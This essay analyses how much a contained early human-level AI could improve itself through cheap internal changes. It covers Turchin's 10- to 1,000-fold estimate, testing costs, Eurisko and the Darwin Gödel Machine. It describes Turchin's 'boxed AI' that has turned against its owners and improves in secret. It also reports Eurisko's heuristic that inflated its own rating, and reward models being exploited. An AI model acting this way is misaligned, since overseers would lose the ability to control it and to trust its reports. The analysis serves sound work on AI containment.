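# How far a contained early AI system could improve itself through cheap internal changes

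## What a contained AI system can and cannot change about itself

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself and its earlier gains make later gains easier or larger. In most accounts, the system can draw on the outside world for more chips, more data and help from people. A narrower case is an early human-level system, about as capable as a skilled person at AI research and programming, that works under containment, which limits the networks, hardware and people it can reach and its access to its own software. Such a system could still make internal changes to its prompts, tools, code or training that need no new hardware and little computing power compared with its original training. Alexey Turchin guessed in 2018 that such changes could raise performance 10 to 1,000 times. Whether an isolated system can improve itself recursively at all was already an open problem in 2015,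 when Yampolskiy asked in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* whether the process needs the internet, people or other AI agents.

### A model on a sealed cluster

Suppose a language model of about human ability runs on a cluster of 1,000 AI chips in a locked room, with no network cable leading out. The operators type in research problems and read the answers, and they let the model read some of the software that runs it. The remaining figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. One copy of the model occupies 8 chips, so 125 copies run at once, and the original training used 20,000 chips for three months.

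A contained AI system cannot upgrade its own hardware. It might well design a better chip, but someone outside would have to pay for the chip, make it in a factory and deliver it.

A neural network's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned in training. Training a replacement at the original scale would take 60,000 chip-months, which is five years of the whole cluster with no copy of the system left running, so full retraining is out of reach in practice. A shorter run that adjusts the existing weights with one percent of that compute is possible, but it would still take the whole cluster 18 days. It would also require permission to overwrite the weights, which the operators in this scenario have not granted.

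Editing the training process (the code, the choice of data, the settings) takes almost no compute, but an edit has no benefit until somebody runs the new process. To learn whether an edit helps, the system has to train a model. A trial with a thousandth of the original training compute would occupy the whole cluster for nearly two days, and even a successful trial would only show how the edit affects a small model.

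Low-level code takes fewer resources to improve. A kernel, for example, is a small, heavily used program that runs one kind of calculation on an AI chip. The model can write a new version as text and run it on a single chip, where timing it and comparing outputs shows whether it is faster and still correct. Changing the kernel doesn't change what the model has learned.

The harness, the software around the model, takes the fewest resources to change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes it as including the prompts, tool definitions, memory, skill libraries and the rules for when to stop. Because an agent can inspect and edit all of these, the survey describes the harness as the most concrete place where an agent "rewrites itself". An edit takes seconds, but testing it on 500 hour-long tasks, spread over 125 copies, occupies the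 cluster for four hours.

Finally, the chips limit how many copies can run, and copies compete with training trials for those chips, but software changes can raise the limit. If storing the weights with fewer digits let a copy fit on 4 chips, 250 copies could run, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. The number of copies matters because Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, concluded that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He argued that a single mind can get stuck in its own habits of thought, while a community tries out many. Copies that share one set of weights presumably share many of those habits, so 250 of them would offer less variety of thought than 250 different scientists.

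For nearly every part of itself that the system can change, testing a change takes more resources than making it. A verifier is whatever the system uses to judge whether a change is good: a rule, a test, an experiment or a person. The system can verify a new kernel inside containment by timing it and checking that its output equals the expected output. It is hard to say what, other than people, could verify a change meant to make the model better at choosing research problems. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided judgement of its own work, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked verifiers. This observation is provisional because their classification was largely automatic and checked by one annotator, and the median paper was only months old.

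### Kinds of containment

Operators can tighten several limits independently, and each removes different things. Cutting the network takes away fresh data, newly published research, rented chips and any place to run a copy elsewhere, but the system still has its harness, kernels and training code. Under a hardware cap, every improvement has to share a fixed supply of computing power, so a training trial on half the cluster shuts down half the copies. The cap also removes one of the advantages that Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, expected AI to have over human brains, the ability to absorb new hardware. It rules out the scenario he imagined, in which a project shows an important result, attracts money and gives its AI hundreds of times as much computing power.

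A contained system's permissions over its own files most directly affect which cheap internal changes it can make. With read access alone, the model can only recommend a new kernel or prompt, and a person must install it. Write access to the harness lets it make the changes that need the fewest resources, and write access to kernels lets it make itself faster. Adding write access to the weights, with enough computing time, lets it change everything except the chips. Two systems equally cut off from the internet can therefore differ enormously in how much they can change themselves.

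The last limit is the system's dependence on people. Chen and colleagues sort self-improvement by who validates a change. A person may review each one, an automatic signal may check changes while people audit the results and control release, or the system may generate, check and apply changes with no human review. Nearly all of the work they surveyed falls in the second group. Strict operators of a contained system would insist on reviewing every change, which would limit progress to the reviewers' pace. But reviewers also supply judgement, and an operator who answers the model's questions gives it data about the world, however secure the containment is. Chips, data and human judgement are all external dependencies, meaning things an improvement needs that the system cannot make inside its limits, so a gain that relies on a reviewer's help is not purely internal.

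### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The idea of a machine that redesigns itself goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) proposed educating an intelligent machine, teaching it "its own construction" and asking it to design a machine both larger and far more economical. His better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper often dated 1965. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky later called an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement"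 a seed AI. He cautioned that a young AI would understand only small parts of itself, and would have to work on those for which its programmers had supplied a clear measure of performance. The kernels on the sealed cluster fit that description well. An AI in the locked room cannot build the larger machine Good wanted, so it can only try to make itself more economical.

These writers use "self-improvement" for gains that a system produces itself. A faster kernel counts if the model writes it, but not if an engineer supplies it. Self-improvement becomes recursive when one gain helps the model find the next, for instance because the time saved by the faster kernel allows further trials. In Yampolskiy's phrase, a recursive system "gets better at getting better". Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory does not. Chen and colleagues use the term more strictly, for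 open-ended systems that also rewrite the criteria by which they judge improvement. The looser sense is enough for considering the size of the gains, because gains can compound, each helping to produce the next, even under a fixed criterion.

Yudkowsky made a related distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In the weak kind, a constant improver works on a growing stock of material. His example is human culture, in which brains stayed much the same while knowledge accumulated and made further knowledge easier to acquire. In the strong kind, the gains make the improver itself more intelligent. A model with frozen weights that collects better notes and tools looks much more like culture than like a seed AI. It could still improve substantially, since culture grew exponentially while brains barely changed.

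### Running faster and reasoning better

Doubling a system's speed gives the same answers in half the time, while improving its reasoning lets it produce answers that it could not produce before. Hall distinguished between the two. He calculated that ten years of progress in chips would let a human-level program run 1,000 times as fast as a person, read an average book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. But he remarked that chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. He left open whether a sped-up AI of average human intelligence would merely get a lot of work done while a cleverer one rapidly improved itself.

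His thousandfold gain came from new hardware, which containment rules out. But he also expected early human-level software to be wasteful, which would leave a contained system room to improve its own efficiency. In 2007, long before anyone could measure it, he guessed that mature, highly optimised code might run a human equivalent in real time on 10 to 100 trillion operations a second, and that early versions would need more. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, and so would be poorly placed to work on themselves. That prediction now looks wrong. By May 2026, according to a company essay that Chen and colleagues cite, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company merged. AI systems learned to program earlier than he expected, and they need that skill to make internal changes to themselves.

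Running faster can also improve a model's answers. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts. If it runs ten times faster and makes ten independent attempts in the time of one, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 40%. The system benefits only if a verifier can pick out the correct attempt, and extra attempts don't help with problems the model has no chance of solving. Chen and colleagues report that using extra computing power for search and revision when a model is in use can improve results more than using it for a larger model. They also report that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to can make their answers worse.

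### How partial gains add up

Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up. Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share f of it now runs s times faster and takes f/s. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before. The whole job therefore runs

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose that thinking and writing code fill 40% of a research cycle on the sealed cluster, and training trials the other 60%. If the model thinks ten times faster, the cycle speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. If it thinks infinitely fast, the factor is still only about 1.7.

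The gain never exceeds 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. A tenfold gain therefore requires that at least 90% of the original time go to work that can be sped up, and a thousandfold gain requires at least 99.9%. Each further speed-up of the same part also helps less. With f at 90%, making that part ten times faster makes the whole 5.3 times faster, and a second tenfold speed-up brings the total to only 9.2. The formula assumes that the list of work stays the same, but a model that reasons better, not just faster, might plan its research so well that half the training trials become unnecessary. In the example above, the cycle would then run 2.9 times faster instead of 1.6.

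The other calculation concerns successive gains. If the first improvement adds 50% to performance and each later one adds half as much as the one before, performance never rises beyond about 2.4 times its starting level, and the first three improvements already bring it to 2.1 times. If every improvement adds 50%, ten of them multiply performance by about 58, and eighteen by more than 1,000. In an intermediate case, the first improvement adds 50%, the second a half of that, the third a third of it, and so on (50%, 25%, 16.7%, 12.5%). Performance then has no ceiling, but it reaches only 3.7 times its starting level after ten improvements and takes 78 to reach 10 times.

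Yampolskiy gives an example of quickly shrinking returns in which a program that optimises other programs for speed is applied to its own source code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing. Those percentages are illustrative, not measured, and together they give a speedup of about 1.24 times. Yudkowsky explained that such a program stops improving because it has a fixed set of routines and cannot find others once it has applied them everywhere. To keep the returns constant, a system would have to keep discovering new kinds of improvement.

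Neither series includes the time needed to find each gain. If each 50% gain takes twice as long to find as the last, ten of them take 1,023 times as long as the first. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if the system's ability to find gains improves faster than the gains become harder to find.

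## The 2018 estimate of a 10- to 1,000-fold gain inside the box

Turchin's 2018 draft paper, *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, estimates that an early human-level AI could improve itself 10- to 1,000-fold under containment. Most of the paper argues more broadly that an AI could become mildly superintelligent even if its gains never compound, because it has so many different parts to improve. The estimate for a contained system takes up only a few lines near the end and depends on the same idea, that modest gains in separate parts of a system multiply into a large one.

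### Thirty sublevels and a billionfold gain

Turchin pictures an AI as a stack of levels, from hardware at the bottom to the final goal at the top, with about 30 sublevels where the AI could change itself. Hardware has four sublevels: faster processors, more processors, specialised chips and new kinds of electronics. Learning ranges from training a neural network to picking up a single valuable fact, such as a password. Code changes range from debugging to replacing the "master algorithm", a term he borrows from Pedro Domingos for the main principle by which the system thinks. Other sublevels cover changing goals, gathering money and other resources, and running several AIs together.

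He then makes three assumptions. First, gains do not make later gains easier. Second, returns within each sublevel shrink logarithmically, so each equal step of progress takes more effort than the last, and he supposes that the gain levels off at about a doubling. Third, the sublevels are independent, so their gains multiply. Thirty doublings give 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. He writes that an AI that started at human level would then equal a billion people and exceed the combined intelligence of humanity, since most people are not scientists.

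Turchin considers a doubling per sublevel very conservative. His separate guesses for individual sublevels are mostly far higher:

| Level | Turchin's guessed gains | Open to a boxed system? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster processors 3; more hardware 1,000 to millions; specialised chips 100 | No |
| Learning | Training millions; experiments and simulations millions; important new facts thousands | Partly |
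| Code | Debugging and optimisation 2; new subprograms 10; rewriting the core 100; improving the process of improvement 10 | Depends on the design |
| Goals | Better intermediate goals 1,000 | Not discussed |
| Number of AIs | 1,000 | Difficult |
| Other resources | 1,000 | Not discussed |

Turchin calls all of these multipliers "guestimates". He multiplies those for a young AI to get about 10^33, but warns against treating the product as a meaningful prediction. He supports the learning and hardware estimates with general references to the history of computing and the recent success of neural networks. He concedes that the gains from rewriting code are much harder to estimate.

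The more cautious figure of 2^30 has a different weakness, because it depends on how finely one divides the list. Splitting "debugging and optimisation" into two sublevels would double the total without changing anything about the AI. The list also includes some changes that would not help at all, such as reward hacking, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Turchin expects that such an AI would probably stop working, so counting reward hacking as a doubling is odd.

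It is also unclear what the multipliers measure. Turchin suggests that an AI ten times better would beat the original by 10 to 1 in a fixed game. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, 10-to-1 odds correspond to a 400-point gap and 1,000-to-1 odds to a 1,200-point gap. But he also equates a billionfold gain with a billion people, and several of his hardware figures are amounts of computing power. A program running 1,000 times faster will not necessarily win 1,000 games for each one it loses.

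### What he leaves to a boxed system

Turchin divides a young AI's development into three stages. A seed AI improves with its makers' help, a boxed AI has turned against its owners but not yet escaped their control, and a runaway AI is loose on the internet. The boxed AI therefore has to improve in secret, without willing helpers. Turchin expects a young AI that cooperates with people to improve faster.

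The boxed AI gets no new hardware. It can learn and have new ideas, but it cannot easily read the whole internet, run a very large simulation or copy itself. Rewriting its own code may also be difficult if the operators keep the program separate from its working memory, though most computers don't physically separate them.

He thinks the boxed AI's most promising route is to write rules about its own rules, as an early program called Eurisko did. For example, it might learn when to abandon an unpromising approach and which methods to transfer from one field to another. He argues that such rules need less testing than new code and are less likely to crash the system. He writes that learning and rules of this kind "may be enough" to raise intelligence 10 to 1,000 times. He gives the same range for a somewhat different mixture, which includes optimising the program's speed and size and some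 new ideas about learning to learn. He supposes that each level of self-improvement might contribute a gain of "several times" while using few resources and posing little risk to the AI.

He gives no calculation for the range in either place, and it does not follow from his other numbers. His guesses for the boxed stage multiply to about 10^15, including a factor of 1,000 for running more AIs, which he elsewhere calls difficult. The thirty doublings don't produce the range either. Without the four hardware sublevels and the five that involve additional AIs, 21 doublings remain, a gain of about two million-fold. The nearest match is 200, the product of his guesses for debugging, new subprograms and improving the process of improvement, but he assigns those gains to the seed stage and never multiplies them on their own.

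This range is still far below a billionfold gain. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 independent doublings, and a thousandfold gain almost exactly ten. If each successful change tripled performance, just over two would reach the bottom of the range and just over six would reach the top. A contained system might well find that many large improvements, but it is less certain that their gains would multiply.

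### When gains multiply

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, divided equally among reading, calculation and checking. Three changes each halve the time of a different part, from 20 minutes to 10. The whole job now takes 30 minutes, so it runs twice as fast, not eight times as fast. Thirty changes that each halved a different thirtieth of the job would also only double its speed. The three gains would multiply to eightfold only if each change halved the time the whole job still took after the others.

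The total gain depends heavily on how much of the remaining time each change affects. Ten changes that each halve all of the remaining time multiply speed by 1,024. If each halves only 90% of the remaining time, the total is about 395. If each affects half of it, the total falls to about 18, and if each affects a quarter, to less than 4. Ten changes that each double the speed of one part of the system could therefore produce a total gain anywhere in Turchin's range, or below it.

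Gains can also overlap. If half the training trials on the sealed cluster are duplicates, a searchable record of past trials could eliminate them and double the rate of research. A better research plan that avoided the same duplicates would also double the rate, but using both would achieve no more than using either alone.

Sometimes, though, two changes help more together than their separate gains suggest. In the earlier example of a model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, having time for ten attempts doesn't help without a verifier to pick out the correct one, and the verifier doesn't help if there is only one attempt. Together they raise the success rate to about 40%. Assuming that gains are independent can therefore understate the total as well as overstate it, so a list of separate gains isn't enough to calculate the total.

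### The evidence from computer chess

Turchin's direct evidence that gains multiply comes from computer chess. He first says that the number of moves a chess program can look ahead grows roughly with the base-3 logarithm of the number of positions it examines, so looking one move further takes about three times the work. He adds that spreading the search over more processor cores brings only logarithmic returns, and that playing strength grows more slowly than search depth, so a program's rating should almost stop rising once it has many cores. But he cites results from Yoshizoe, Kishimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Scalable Distributed Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, as showing that when the number of cores and the speed of each core rise together, their effects multiply.

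Those results come from artificial game trees designed for testing search programs, not from chess. Yoshizoe and colleagues searched these trees with Monte-Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the time. The method plays a game to its end with partly random moves, records the winner, and uses the accumulated results to choose which branch to explore next. Normally each result is sent all the way back to the starting position, and on a large cluster these messages overwhelm the processor that stores that position. The researchers changed the algorithm to keep searching a promising branch and go back only when another looks better. On clusters of up to 1,200 cores, the best speedup was 740-fold, at least 62% of perfect scaling.

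That is far better than logarithmic returns, so the experiment contradicts part of the argument Turchin cites it to support. It also provides little evidence about whether gains multiply across levels, because cores and processor speed are both hardware, which containment holds fixed, and both increase the number of simulated games per second. Twice as many cores, each twice as fast, do about four times the work, so the gains multiply when measured as speed. They only add when measured as search depth, since each doubling lets a chess program look just 0.63 of a move further ahead under Turchin's formula, and two doublings add up to 1.26 moves. Even a 740-fold speedup would extend the search by only six moves.

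Software and hardware did interact in the experiment, because the gain from extra cores depended on the algorithm. A simpler version of the program, without the change to the search order, scaled poorly, and earlier distributed programs by another researcher had gained nothing meaningful beyond 32 cores. A contained system might therefore get much more from the chips it already has by improving its software. But Turchin's calculation requires the software and hardware gains to be independent, and here they are not. Yoshizoe and colleagues also expected play to weaken somewhat when very many simulated games run at once, because each starts before the results of the others arrive. So a 740-fold gain in speed would improve play less than running 740 times as many simulated games one after another.

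### The cost of confirming a small gain

Turchin calls testing the most time-consuming part of self-improvement. He reports, from a conversation with the chess programmer S. Markov, that confirming a new version of a chess program is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions. He gives the example of 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses. A home computer can play such a match in about a day.

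With draws ignored, two equally strong programs would win 5,000 games each on average, but chance alone would move the count by a standard deviation of 50 games. A score of 5,050 is therefore only one standard deviation above an even result. An equally good program would do at least that well in about one match in six, which is too often for high confidence. In general, the lead in standard deviations after n games is

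2 × (win rate − 0.5) × √n

so a version that wins 50.5% of its games needs about 40,000 of them to be two standard deviations ahead. Turchin's 10,000 would be enough for a version that wins 51%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of games. Draws reduce the effect of chance, so a match with many draws needs fewer games to confirm the same lead in points.

Even a 40,000-game test would miss a real improvement about half the time if the new version wins 50.5% of games, because its average result would be right at the threshold of two standard deviations. With 90,000 games, it would pass about 84% of the time.

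Progress in steps this small would be slow. Turchin counts a system as ten times better if it wins by 10 to 1. By that measure, a system would need about 115 successive versions, each winning 50.5% of its games against the last, to become ten times better, and about 345 to become 1,000 times better. At 40,000 games per version and 10,000 games a day, the tests alone would take 460 days for the tenfold gain and nearly four years for the 1,000-fold gain. These figures exclude the time spent testing changes that fail. Testing several changes at once would save time, but a good change could then hide a bad one.

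The same problem arises with research tasks in the sealed cluster. If the model succeeds at half of them and a change to the harness raises this to 51%, confirming the rise at two standard deviations takes about 20,000 tasks with each version. If each task lasts an hour, the 125 copies need more than 13 days. A smaller trial of 500 tasks per version takes eight hours but can reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more.

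Large gains are much easier to confirm. A version that wins 60% of its games is two standard deviations above an even record after 100 games, and timing a kernel is enough to confirm that it runs twice as fast. Small improvements in reasoning therefore need the most testing. This casts some doubt on Turchin's claim that rules about rules need less testing than code. A new rule for approaching problems may change the model's answers on every kind of task, and timing the model doesn't show whether those answers have improved.

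Rare failures also require more testing, because an average score can hide them. To be 95% confident that a new version fails catastrophically in fewer than one task in 1,000, the system must complete about 3,000 test tasks without such a failure. Turchin also expects the amount of testing to grow exponentially as the system becomes more complex, because the number of possible internal states does. He suggests that this might cancel out exponential growth in the AI's power, but he leaves the question open because nobody knows the relevant quantities.

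An AI that edits its core program would normally edit a copy, because changing code while it is running can crash it. It could then shut itself down and start the copy, at the risk that the copy doesn't work, or it could run both at once and compare them. On a fixed cluster, running both leaves fewer chips for each.

### The hardware-bound objection

The LessWrong post *AI boxing for hardware bound agents* argues that the gains would be much smaller. By the time anyone builds a human-level AI, people will already have found most of the easy improvements, and the rest will require superhuman intelligence. The first such AI would have to compete with some 200 years of human work on thinking machines. Building it would also take far more computing power and training data than running it, and more than the AI itself would have. The post concludes that the AI would be no better at recursive self-improvement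 than the first human was. In the comments, the author expects the first system to run at about human speed on hardware costing at least $10 million, then to speed up over years as chips improve.

If this is right, containment removes the main source of progress, and the 10- to 1,000-fold range is far too high. A commenter in the same discussion replies that it would be a coincidence if the easy improvements ran out just as machines reached human level. Chess programs kept improving after they reached human level, and the improvements did not take superhuman intelligence. The commenter also argues that a first AI is more like a child who can read all of mathematics and computer science, the latest AI research and its own source code than like a first human, who knew nothing of logic gates and had no reason to look for them.

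A first working system is also rarely well optimised. The commenter imagines an AI that doubles its speed by making better use of the processor cache, a small, fast memory that reduces the time the processor spends waiting for data. The doubling is invented, like Turchin's multipliers, but a contained system with write access to its own code could make this kind of change using few resources. It would supply one of the 3.3 doublings needed for a tenfold gain. Later in the same scenario, the AI trades on the stock market, hires computers over the internet and starts biological experiments, all of which containment would prevent.

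The commenter also questions whether the first system would run at human speed. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, today's model could do in about two years all the computing that a constantly upgraded machine of the same price could have done in the past. An AI that needed 20 years' worth of experience would then have to absorb it ten times faster than a person. The post's author objects that people don't spend every second of their first 20 years learning. The system would have this speed from the start, so it would not count as self-improvement.

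The reply is convincing against the claim that human-level intelligence could find nothing more to improve, but weaker against the claim about hardware. Chess programmers kept getting faster machines and could check each change by playing games, while a contained AI has to work with the chips it was given and has no comparable test for many of its own skills.

Whether a gain is easy also depends on who is looking for it. An engineer may ignore a change that would take two weeks and save 1% of the running time, but copies of a model that are already running might try hundreds of such changes, as long as each is easy to verify. So people may have made the changes worth their time and still have left many that are worth an AI's.

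### Limits on self-improving software

Yampolskiy collected more general arguments against recursive self-improvement, some of which would apply even to a system with unlimited hardware. Some tasks have a maximum level of performance. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, so no system can improve on perfect play. Other tasks cannot be solved exactly, or can be solved only with an impractical amount of computing. These limits matter for an AI that is already close to them, but we cannot infer from them whether an early human-level system could improve tenfold.

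A result by Matt Mahoney applies more directly to a sealed system. Suppose a program receives no input and repeatedly rewrites itself. Anyone who has the original program can reproduce its nth version by repeating the process n times, so the original and the number n fully describe that version. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so the nth version can contain very little information that was not in the original. A thousand rewrites add about 10 bits, and a million about 20. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice, and Turchin cites Mahoney's work as partial support for assuming logarithmic gains.

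But the theorem limits how much information a program can contain, which is different from how well it can perform. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program that works out excellent play from them contains hardly any more information in this sense than the rules do. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is a practical example. A sealed program cannot produce information that does not follow from what it already has, such as the result of an experiment outside the room. Each question or correction from an operator is an input, so the theorem does not apply to a system that talks to people.

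Other limits concern verification. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property, such as being very intelligent. This defeats a blind search through all programs, though Yampolskiy grants that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem. Löb's theorem raises a related difficulty for an AI that requires mathematical proof before it changes itself. A consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own soundness, so the AI could not prove that a successor reasoning in the same way would believe only true things. An AI that accepts statistical evidence avoids this obstacle but has to spend resources on testing.

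Those tests need a standard for comparing versions of an AI. Yampolskiy asks which version is more intelligent if one is better at chess and the other at poker, and he argues that every change involves such a trade-off. This seems too strong, since a kernel that produces identical answers in half the time loses nothing. His claim is more plausible for changes to the weights or to rules of thought, where a gain in mathematics may come with a loss in an area nobody has tested. Measuring intelligence above the tester's own level is harder still, and he considers it an unsolved problem.

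Yampolskiy also worries that errors that look harmless will accumulate like mutations until they corrupt the system or its judgement of new versions. This danger grows with the number of changes. If each accepted change had a 1% chance of introducing a hidden error, a system that made 115 changes would have a 69% chance of containing at least one. A few large improvements would therefore be safer for the AI than hundreds of small ones, and easier to test.

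Finally, an AI may be too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have lifted himself out of a swamp, and suggests that it could grow worse as the AI becomes more complex. This would seriously hinder a complete redesign, but it would hinder cheap internal changes less, because an engineer can speed up a kernel without understanding what the rest of the model has learned. Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible: if a program can turn itself into one that solves a problem, it could already solve that problem. In that sense, a model that writes itself a faster kernel gains no new ability. But it does get answers sooner, which on a fixed cluster frees computing time for work it could not otherwise have done.

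## Programs that rewrite their own rules and tools

Turchin's precedent for a boxed AI that writes rules about its own rules was Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976. Its predecessor, AM, invented mathematical concepts by making small changes to existing ones. Lenat had given AM 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide those changes, and it did well until it reached fields for which it had no good heuristics. He wanted Eurisko to write the missing heuristics itself.

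### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a record with labelled entries for when the rule applied, what it did and how useful it had been (Lenat, 1983). One heuristic could therefore examine and rewrite another. For example, Eurisko applied a rule that suggested generalising anything that had often succeeded to a heuristic called H12, and replaced an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never really relevant, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tracked how each performed, and permanently kept one that forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

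Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a naval wargame set in space. Each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the designs usually decide the battle. Lenat entered 146 concepts for the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the design, simulated battles between the variants, and derived new design rules from the differences between winners and losers. Its alterations were random at first, but the new rules soon guided them.

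The search ended with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. A typical opponent brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko usually lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost 5, and after five exchanges the opponent had none left. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

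The second win is a small example of recursive self-improvement. While preparing for the first tournament, Eurisko had formed the general rule that the best design is usually close to an extreme, but not at it. The following year, this rule quickly led it to a ship with almost no defence, which was key to the new fleet. Lenat did not measure how much faster the second search was.

Most of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people aboard, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat readily accepted that such discoveries had little to do with real naval design, since his aim was to win the tournament.

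A contained system could run this kind of search, because the rulebook and the simulator were both inside the machine, but it would lack the help Lenat gave. The search took 1,300 hours of computing, and he went through the results about a hundred times, once every 12 hours or so, removing heuristics he thought wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, which was an impression rather than a measurement, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the unusual designs and identified most of the valuable ones, while he identified the rest and caught errors that would have wasted much of its running time.

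### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko was much worse at changing its own program than at changing fleets. Lenat had represented its control code as ordinary concepts so that it could edit them, but he reports that its edits always introduced bugs. It occasionally improved other parts of its code. For instance, it discovered that a fast test for whether two things are identical could often replace a slower test for whether they are equal, but most of the replacements it then made were mistakes.

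Eurisko also created a heuristic that inflated its own rating. This early heuristic, H59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat at first could not see why. Whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko could have edited any safeguard he wrote too, so he finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not change it. Chen and colleagues describe a modern equivalent, in which language models that supply their own training rewards learn to exploit their own judgements. Letting a system edit its own measure of success is therefore dangerous even if its only goal is to improve, because a false gain looks the same as a real one.

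The larger difficulty was finding good heuristics. In mathematics, 500 hours of running produced 11 valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to the field. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) admitted that learning heuristics by discovery had proved much harder than expected, and stressed how much depends on how a program represents its knowledge. AM had worked by editing short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, a small edit to the definition of one mathematical concept often yields another meaningful concept. But a heuristic could take more than a page of Lisp, and a small edit usually ruined it.

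To fix this, Lenat broke each heuristic into many small labelled parts, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to succeed again. Eurisko could invent new kinds of parts itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but people did much of the redesign over six years. According to LessWrong's page on Eurisko, people also had to enter concepts and starting heuristics by hand for every domain, which led Lenat to begin Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts.

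Lenat also concluded that automated discovery needs a way to carry out or simulate experiments. A human expert at a terminal could sometimes stand in for the outside world, but a contained system would then depend on someone outside it. He pointed out that a simulator limits what a program can learn. For example, a program with a Newtonian simulator might rediscover Newton's laws but would not discover Einstein's.

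Researchers were soon disappointed. Haase (1987) remarked in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to promise "super-intelligent machines" but that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed. Eurisko's results were hard to check because the fate of its source code was unknown until after Lenat's death in 2023. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code was found in public archives.

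### An agent that edits its own harness

A language model can make a sensible change to a page of code, which removes the obstacle that held Eurisko back for years. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits language models with making the Gödel machine practical. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 as a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

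The system starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model in a harness with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. The agent can rewrite any of its own code, but the model's weights stay frozen. Each cycle produces one new version of the agent.

The cycle begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The chance of choosing a version is proportional to

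1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

where the score is the share of test problems it solves. With equal numbers of offspring, a version that solves 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. But once it has ten working offspring, its chance falls slightly below that of a 20% version with none. The search therefore returns to neglected versions instead of always building on the current best.

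Next, a language model reads records of the parent's attempts at the test problems and describes one feature that might help. The parent receives this description as an ordinary programming task and adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The new version then attempts 10 coding problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising versions attempt 200 in total. Every version that still works joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

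Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two sets of coding problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real problems in existing Python software, the best version solved 50.0% of the problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems used in the search. On the full benchmark it rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The 50 problems were no easier for the original agent than the full benchmark, so the search had probably either partly fitted the agent's harness to them or picked a version that was lucky on them.

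Many of the improvements were ordinary. The agent became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a problem, take earlier attempts into account, and have a model choose the best result. The SWE-bench version matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but it did not match the best private agents. The Polyglot version far surpassed Aider, an agent that people had developed against that benchmark for a year.

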